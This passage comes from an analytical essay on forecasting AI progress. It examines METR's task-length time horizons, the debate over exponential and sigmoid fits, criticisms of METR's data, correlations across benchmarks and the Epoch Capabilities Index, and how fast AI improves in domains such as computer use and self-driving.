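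Sood and colleagues also found that neither Moore's law nor a similar law for disk storage held for every technology, even within a single market. Their fitted growth rate was about 13% a year for light-emitting diodes and 2% for incandescent bulbs. But they tracked each technology on only one measure, so their results cannot show whether progress on one task spreads to others. Computer chips provide more relevant evidence. After clock speeds stalled, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Programs that could divide their work among the processors kept getting much faster, while programs that had to run one step at a time gained far less.

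## Exponential and sigmoid fits to AI task-length data

Farmer and Lafond could test extrapolation on dozens of technologies, but METR's is the one main data series on the length of tasks that AI can do. People who fit exponentials and people who fit sigmoids are using nearly the same few points.

### How METR built the series

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take a person between a minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each assigned a length of eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single-step questions that take a person up to 30 seconds. It needed them because OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, scored zero on everything longer.

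METR timed people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and recorded more than 800 attempts. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. On tasks with graded scores, an AI passes if it reaches a human level of performance.

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of them had measured human completion times. The table shows doubling times in days on both suites, with intervals where METR gives them.

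| Period | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figure since 2019 did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The figure since 2023 fell by a fifth because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR included.

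Individual models' time horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR on the method's limits (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he was more confident in the growth rate. If a task suite happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together, and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper.

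### One sigmoid, or two multiplied together

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR counted as the state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their simpler model is a single logistic curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two constants set the steepness of the curve and the date of its inflection point, which Ge and colleagues estimate as 6 June 2025. They present this date as a correction to METR, which they understood to have found an inflection point far in the future. In the current version of its paper, METR gives no such date and calls a plateau "essentially impossible" to predict from its data.

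Their second model offers a reason for a slowdown. It treats reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, as a separate technology that multiplies the abilities of the underlying model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a separate sigmoid, and reasoning ability is set to zero for models without reasoning training. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint's date. On this account, gains from larger models and more data were slowing in late 2024, reasoning kept the total growing, and growth will end unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

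Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, then ever more slowly in percentage terms, and levels off after the last. Suppose two sigmoids each double every year at first, with inflection points in years 5 and 15. In year 0 both are growing, so their product doubles about every six months. By year 10 the first sigmoid has levelled off and the product doubles every year. At its growth rate in year 20, the product would take 33 years to double.

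The product's growth never speeds up in this example, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because of the 1 inside its brackets, which the theorem leaves out. While reasoning is tiny, the bracket stays close to 1 and adds almost nothing to growth. Once reasoning is large, the bracket grows nearly as fast as reasoning does. The theorem therefore shows how growth would end if no new technology arrived, but it does not explain the acceleration since 2024.

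The supposed inflection date for reasoning is also poorly supported. At most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, and all of them came out before that date. Data from before a sigmoid's inflection point constrain its ceiling only weakly.

### Which errors count

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons. Every horizon in the data is under three hours, so the errors must be in squared minutes. The last column gives the square root, a typical error in minutes.

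| Curve | What the fit aimed at | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | Results on each task | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | Results on each task | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Results on each task | 2,875 | 54 |

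The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. Whether error is measured in minutes or logarithms matters a great deal when horizons run from two seconds to almost three hours. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two, and gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon 10% above its measured 173 minutes. The 10% error counts about 3,300 times as much as the tenfold error in squared minutes, but the tenfold error counts nearly 600 times as much as the 10% error in squared logarithms.

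A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons rose by roughly similar amounts per month during 2025, which looks like the middle of a sigmoid. A fit in logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so it is the natural choice for testing whether growth has been exponential since 2019. Someone who suspects that the trend changed recently has reason to give recent models more weight, but the result then depends on only a handful of points.

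All these errors are also in-sample: Ge and colleagues scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. A sigmoid has one more adjustable constant than an exponential, and with a very distant ceiling it is practically an exponential, so the best sigmoid can never fit the same data worse than the best exponential on the same measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unfair for both reasons and say that newer data are needed to settle the question. Jonas Moss reaches a similar conclusion in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026).

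### What the next models showed

The single sigmoid is a logistic curve, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, and newer data can test that ceiling. METR originally estimated task lengths of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. A curve that passes close to both estimates reaches about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

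METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above this 3.3-hour ceiling, but its interval was wide enough that the ceiling remained possible. METR had listed the model in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. It added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint's date. The table compares the estimates, in hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview with values from the sigmoid and two exponentials.

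| Model | METR's estimate | Ceiling of the single sigmoid | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 15 |

The slower exponential starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model that Ge and colleagues used. The faster one starts from Opus 4.5, which METR put at 320 minutes on the revised suite. METR published the 89-day figure before either model in the table came out, so it was a successful forecast, though it reached less than five months ahead. The sigmoid and the slower exponential use the original suite, and the revision raised some horizons by about half. Both predictions would still be far too low if they were raised by half.

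Measurement error could explain some of the gap, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, examines how much. Replacing the logistic success curve with other reasonable shapes lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model did very well on the five public RE-Bench tasks. Errors in the human timings might account for another 30%, although Barry can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

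A model's estimated horizon can even fall when the model succeeds on more tasks. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. None of these changes alone brings Opus 4.6 down to 3.3 hours. Combining several of the worst cases would, but Barry finds that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within METR's published intervals.

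The Mythos Preview figure is weaker evidence because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks hard enough for the best models. The figure may also understate what the launched model can do, since METR tested an early version that Barry considers notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

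The two-part model is harder to test. According to Ge and colleagues, its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. It therefore shared the slower exponential's error in February, when it projected roughly four hours and METR measured 12. It could still be right about when growth will stop, but testing that requires data from the second half of 2026, and the series on this suite ends with Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

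Alexander mocks the June 2025 inflection point as premature. Ge and colleagues described a more modest aim, which was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They call their method an alternative to METR's, not a definitive rebuttal. Their 15 data points support the point about fragility, since a curve with a nearby ceiling fits them well. But Ge and colleagues also wrote that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear". Measurements over the next few months contradicted these near-term claims.

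### What a doubling measures

All these curves share an assumption about the vertical axis. In METR's success formula, a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, drop this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their first model is

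ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and α is the ability of the AI. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, and it can bend anywhere as long as it never falls. If f is a straight line, the formula is the same as METR's, except that all AI models share one slope.

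Their second model uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from the same right and wrong answers. Each task gets its own difficulty, which depends partly on its human time and partly on the family of similar tasks it belongs to. The model also allows for repeated runs giving similar results. In 83% of cases, an AI either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, compared with the expected 60% or so if the runs had been independent.

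To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both models beat a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures, although the gain for most individual AI models was within the margin of error.

The fitted f is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. One possible reason is that some of the time spent on short tasks adds minutes without making the problem harder. In METR's recordings of tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, human testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time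 reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's intervals. It does not overturn the overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plot each AI's ability, α, instead of its horizon and rescale it to fit METR's chart, the points almost exactly match METR's estimates. METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so a local bend hardly changes it. The chart is a good record of ability on these tasks, but the hours and minutes on its axis can be misleading, especially between two and 30 minutes.

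This matters for the sigmoid debate because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and nobody knows the shape of f beyond that. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons could level off while ability keeps improving as fast as before, and METR's chart could show a sigmoid without any slowdown in the AI. If there is another flat stretch, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability.

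### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the underlying data are too poor to support any curve. HCAST's timings came from 140 engineers, whom METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. He calculates that METR's chart relies on about three successful timings per task. METR also paid the engineers by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly.

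The bonuses complicate that last point. According to Witkin, anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate for the average time spent on the task, and the fastest person received the full rate for that time. For someone earning $80 an hour on a task that averaged two hours, the bonuses were $80 and $160. An extra hour earned another $80 but risked losing the $160 bonus, so working slowly paid mainly for people with no hope of being fastest. Kwa and colleagues report that people also gave up early to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR counted only the successes, which may make the long tasks look shorter than they are.

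Barry expects the opposite error for the longest tasks. He estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With that much noise, METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest.

METR mainly answers that such errors change the height of the trend more than its slope. If every horizon were half as long, AI would reach a one-month horizon only one doubling later, or about seven months at the long-run pace. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

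That answer is weaker for the recent acceleration. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the growth rate in 2025. If the latest horizons were really half as long as METR thinks, there would have been one fewer doubling. The horizon has doubled about 13 times since GPT-2, so removing one doubling lengthens the overall doubling time by only 8%. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Opus 4.5 it doubled about six times, so removing one lengthens that period's doubling time by 20%, from 89 days to about 107.

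Witkin also suspects that models saw some of the answers in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found that 11 of those consisted of tasks with public solutions. Barry's test without public tasks partly addresses this concern, since most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. But the test doesn't appear to cover all the tasks Witkin worries about. Barry removed 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the revised suite, or 18%, whereas Witkin cites a figure of about 34% with public solutions for HCAST as a whole.

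Another critique, *How to game the METR plot* (2025), points out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range that contained the leading 2025 models' time horizons. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

Witkin's remaining complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and he argues that its headline result should have been performance on the messier half, where no model succeeded on more than 30% of tasks. The current version of METR's paper reports higher scores, at least on tasks of under an hour, where success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner half. But even METR's messiest task was rated only 8 out of 16 for messiness, while Kwa and colleagues estimate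 that writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

Kwa concedes that automatic scoring makes this problem hard to avoid, because AI companies can train on any task that a program can score. To keep a benchmark of such tasks from overstating what models can do in real work, METR would have to build more realistic training problems than the companies do.

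## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

METR's tasks come mostly from software, so its chart can't show whether AI is also improving at office work, map reading or chemistry. Other benchmarks cover some of these areas, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the rest. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

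Scores can rise together for several reasons, so these correlations do not by themselves show that progress in programming spreads to other tasks. Scores that rise together can also rise at very different speeds.

### The first principal component

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a table of scores a single number per model can explain. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation to put the benchmarks on the same scale. A computer then finds the weights, with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary most across models. That weighted sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

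With two benchmarks, we can draw each model as a dot, with one score on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. If the scores are correlated, the dots form a long cloud along a diagonal. The first component is a model's position along the cloud, and the second is how far the model lies to one side of the diagonal.

If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains this share of the variance:

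(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The first principal component would explain 8% of the variance in scores across 12 unrelated benchmarks, and 81% across 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found a similar result on a leaderboard from July 2026, where the average correlation was 0.79 and the first component explained 79% of the variance. A large first component therefore adds little information beyond the high average correlation.

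Psychologists call such a shared dimension a general factor. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed general intelligence as the reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar data. The first principal component explained about half of the variance, with positive and fairly even weights on the benchmarks. The second was barely larger than random numbers would produce. Its weights were positive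 on office and computer-use tasks and negative on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores on this component and GPT-5 had the lowest, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

Burnham offers two explanations for the first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Customers want all of these abilities, so developers improve them all at once. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores.

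AI systems have been narrow in some cases and broad in others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

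### Predicting one benchmark from others

Principal component analysis finds a first component in any table of numbers, even random ones. Kearns (2026) therefore argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the method describes data without giving a testable model. Predicting scores left out of the analysis is a more demanding check.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made such predictions for an earlier generation of AI. They analyzed the scores of 77 base models, which have learned only to continue text, on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. In a similar analysis of chatbots, they used three components to predict results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model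 takes many actions in a row. Predictions fitted on weaker models were close to the actual results for the top tenth, which included GPT-4. Programming scores had a large weight in these predictions. They also published forecasts for future models, which were largely accurate for models released over the next four months, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

The ECI rests on a stronger assumption, that one number per model is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out its formula:

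score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the same as in METR's formula, so a model scores 50% when C equals D.

The formula lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and their difficulties, estimated from models that took both, are 0 and 3. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If another model has taken only the hard one and scored 38%, its capability must be about 2.5.

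Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026.

On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the fitted formula explains on average 71% of the variance in scores, though Ho and colleagues fitted it to these same scores. Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several score lower than it predicts on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern.

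Rankings from other sources mostly agree with the index. *Messier* (2026) builds a scale from a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models correlates at 0.84 with the ECI's. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares the ECI with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and finds a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models. The second correlation is more informative because it compares the ECI with human preference ratings, which the ECI leaves out.

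The most direct check on new models is *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), which used scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. For each of 27 newly released models, it predicted the model's remaining scores from five known ones and data from before the model's release. Half of the predictions were within 4.83 percentage points of the actual score. Relations between benchmarks that held for older models therefore largely held for newer ones, at least on public benchmarks that developers could see and train for.

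Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two components explain over 90% of the variance in every complete table they had. But the complete tables were small. One had 13 benchmarks and only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two components would explain a good deal of the variance in any table that size.

### Perfect correlation at unequal speeds

Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months for one skill and every 20 months for another. The table shows both horizons over five years. The last two rows show the logarithms of the horizons after standardising, the step before principal component analysis.

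| Months | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast skill | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Slow skill | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Logarithm of fast skill, standardised | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Logarithm of slow skill, standardised | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The logarithm of the fast skill is always five times that of the slow one, so their correlation is exactly 1 and the first component explains all of the variance. Yet after five years the fast skill has improved 32,768-fold and the slow one eightfold. Standardising removes this difference in speed because it divides each column by its own spread. Rank correlations don't reflect it either, because the models rank in the same order on both skills.

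A high correlation between a fast-improving skill and a slow-improving one supports the claim that the slow one will keep improving as long as the fast one does, though not necessarily at the same rate. Forecasting when AI will reach a given level at the slow skill also requires knowing how much that skill improves each time the fast one doubles. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon for some judgment task could track the index just as closely but double only once every 25 points.

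The ECI formula allows for such differences because every benchmark has its own α. For example, two benchmarks might both have a difficulty of 2, but one has an α of 2 and the other an α of 0.4. When capability rises from 2 to 3, the score on the steeper benchmark goes from 50% to 88% and the score on the shallower one from 50% to 60%, even though both fit the same scale perfectly. But α alone doesn't measure the speed of progress, because a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks also has a shallow curve.

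Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but its method scales both to the level of the general index. Equal values therefore don't mean that AI is equally good at both, and comparing progress between domains requires a measure that keeps its original units, such as a doubling time.

### Models from different years

The correlations also depend on which models researchers compare. Epoch AI points out that when two models are released years apart, the newer one is usually better at almost every task. Data that run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will therefore show high correlations between nearly any two skills that have improved.

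A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a trend, which depends only on the release date and is shared by both benchmarks, and a part specific to the model, which is unrelated across the benchmarks. If the trend has variance T and the specific part has variance S, the correlation between the benchmarks is T/(T + S). When T is 2.7 times S, the correlation is 0.73, the same as Epoch AI's median. But among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero, so knowing which scored highest on one benchmark would not help predict which scored highest on the other.

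Several studies have tried to remove the effect of time. Zhu used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but covers only the variance the benchmarks share. Across 96 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately, the general factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variance. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor still accounted for 59.6%, a substantial share. The 95% interval for the estimated 14.9-point drop runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop, so the data don't settle how much of the general factor is a time trend.

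Krakauer divided models by period instead and analysed four older benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, though he calls the results provisional. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if no general factor existed.

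Correlations are also lower when researchers use more finely divided tests. *ReLE* (2026) scores mainly Chinese models on 22 kinds of ability and finds an average correlation of only about 0.26. Developers had tuned some of these systems to use software tools, which may have lowered the figure. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements over the number of factors partly to test collections that cover too few kinds of ability.

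Correlation between scores among models of the same date is better evidence of a common cause than correlation over time. It still doesn't show whether Burnham's deep or contingent world is the real one, because a company with more computing power and staff can train for each skill separately and do better on all of them.

### Which tasks become benchmarks

Researchers build benchmarks for tasks they can score, and developers report results on those where they expect progress. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Its formula also requires a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably favours mathematics and reasoning. The forum post *General capability* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that models' abilities influence which tests exist.

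This selection tends to raise the correlations, because skills that nobody can score, or on which nobody expects progress, rarely enter the table. Even if they did, the ECI formula might not identify them as separate skills. When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the formula can fit the data by assigning that benchmark a very high difficulty. The scores would look the same whether the models were about to improve or lacked an ability that more progress in programming would never give them.

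There is also some selection in the other direction. Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. That would bring more of the models' weaknesses into the data, but only those that somebody has found a way to score.

### What would show transfer

An accurate prediction about a kind of task that developers had not trained for would be good evidence of transfer. Researchers would have to publish the prediction before testing the models and include how fast scores would rise as well as which models would do best. The prediction would also have to beat one based on release date alone, since newer models might improve at the task for reasons unrelated to their programming ability. Burnham proposes a simpler test of whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general component. He adds that outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual,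 because they don't know what the models saw in training.

Zhu's results meet part of this standard. For each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools, he predicted models' scores from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. Release date and model scale explained 46% of the variance in the predicted benchmarks' scores, while a model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77%. The general factor therefore contains information that the release date doesn't. But the 11 predictors included the other three work-like benchmarks, the scores were standardised, and there is no evidence that developers hadn't trained their models for such tasks.

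On forecasting, a less familiar kind of test, a higher general factor did not always go with better scores. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave 28 models reports from a simulated strategy game and asked for a range of likely future values, such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. Models with a higher ECI forecast better at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42, interval −0.72 to −0.02). The stronger models forecast continued growth, and their upper estimates were too high when growth broke down.

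In simulated epidemics where cases grew exponentially and then fell, the correlation between a model's ECI and its forecasting performance was −0.62. It was +0.61 when the growth before the fall was linear. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether a value would pass a set threshold, models with a higher ECI did better. On real COVID-19 case numbers, stronger models did worse than weaker ones when the data had no labels, but better when the researchers named the country and the starting date.

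## How fast different domains have improved

To compare how fast skills improve, researchers need a unit that means roughly the same thing in every domain. Correlations can't show these rates. In July 2025, METR tried to provide such a unit by estimating time horizons outside its own software tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* covers nine benchmarks, along with METR's own suite and records of Tesla's driver-assistance software. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some evidence of how long the tasks take people.

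In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, so METR's own suite was not an outlier. Horizons in computer use, where a model operates a desktop or website as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about once every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

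### How METR turned scores into horizons

Many leaderboards give only one percentage per model, so METR had to estimate each model's time horizon from that score. On METR's own suite, the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time task length doubles. METR assumed the same rate for other benchmarks and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take ten minutes and half take two hours. A model with a 30-minute horizon should succeed on 72% of the short tasks and 23% of the long ones, or about 48% overall. METR would therefore assign a 30-minute horizon to a model that scores 48%.

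On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave estimates within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. But a wrong slope distorts the estimated rate of progress as well as the level. When a score rises from 10% to 90% on tasks of equal length, the assumed slope implies that the horizon grew 160-fold. If the odds of failure actually rise 3.3-fold with each doubling of task length, the horizon grew only 13-fold. METR found that the shortcut overstated growth on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, because the true slope there is much steeper than the assumed one. METR had no task-by-task results for either computer-use benchmark, so its finding that computer use keeps pace depends on a slope taken from software tasks.

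Some of the human times are rough estimates too. For MATH, a collection of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he assigned 8 minutes to easy problems, 20 to medium and 40 to hard, based on how long they had typically taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR considers each benchmark's result noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

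The choice of domains is a bigger problem. METR points out that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The sample may also favour fast-improving domains, because nearly all the tasks take little effort to score and people may tend to publish benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Because computer use was the only domain with very short horizons, the study can't show whether weak domains usually catch up or stagnate.

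### A gap in level and a gap in speed

A domain whose horizon is one-fiftieth of the leading domain's is 5.6 doublings behind. It would reach the leading domain's present level in just under two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but would take more than nine years if it doubled every 20 months, as Tesla's did.

The leading domain will have improved further by then. The table shows how many times shorter the lagging domain's horizon is than the leading domain's, if the leading domain's horizon doubles every four months.

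| Lagging domain's doubling time | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 months | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 months | 50 | 264 | 1,390 | 7,350 |

In the middle row, jaggedness measured as a ratio never shrinks, but the weak domain still reaches any given level two years after the strong one. The bottom row is much worse for a forecast of broad capability, because the weak domain may delay any job that needs both skills.

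METR suggested that even domains where AI can replace people for only seconds or minutes may reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour working week takes about ten doublings. That would take less than three and a half years if each doubling took four months, but 17 years at Tesla's pace.

A gap in time horizons is also hard to translate into a gap in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that, between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks in METR's suite are barely harder for AI. If computer use has a similar range, a fiftyfold gap could close sooner than the number of doublings suggests.

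### Computer use

In the original OSWorld benchmark, models often chose the right action but clicked in the wrong place. The OSWorld paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the 550 failures it examined. Most of the tasks were also short and narrow. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces them with complete professional workflows that run across several applications. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports 108 workflows, with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists different failures for these workflows, including problems with tracking constraints, handling information that isn't visible on the screen, and checking results.

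OSWorld 2.0 has a partial score, which averages how much of each task a model completed, and a full or "binary" score, which counts only fully completed tasks. A model that did 80% of every task would get a partial score of 80% and a full score of zero. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model with more than a trillion parameters got a partial score of 53.3% and a full score of 21.2%.

We can convert these scores into very rough horizons with METR's shortcut if we assume every task takes 1.6 hours. The full score, which is the only one that matches METR's definition of success, gives about 21 minutes, and the partial score gives nearly two hours. In METR's figures, the computer-use horizon was around two minutes in March 2025. Growth from two minutes to 21 by August 2026, when the Qwen result came out, would mean a doubling about every five months. That fits METR's finding, but the tasks are different,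 we again borrowed the slope, and another model may have done better.

Even scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on the 82 tasks that run offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets models type commands directly into the operating system, whereas the main official results usually come from models limited to the graphical interface.

### Driving and robots

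For Tesla, METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the human taking over) as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, averaging one every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is 50% when t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

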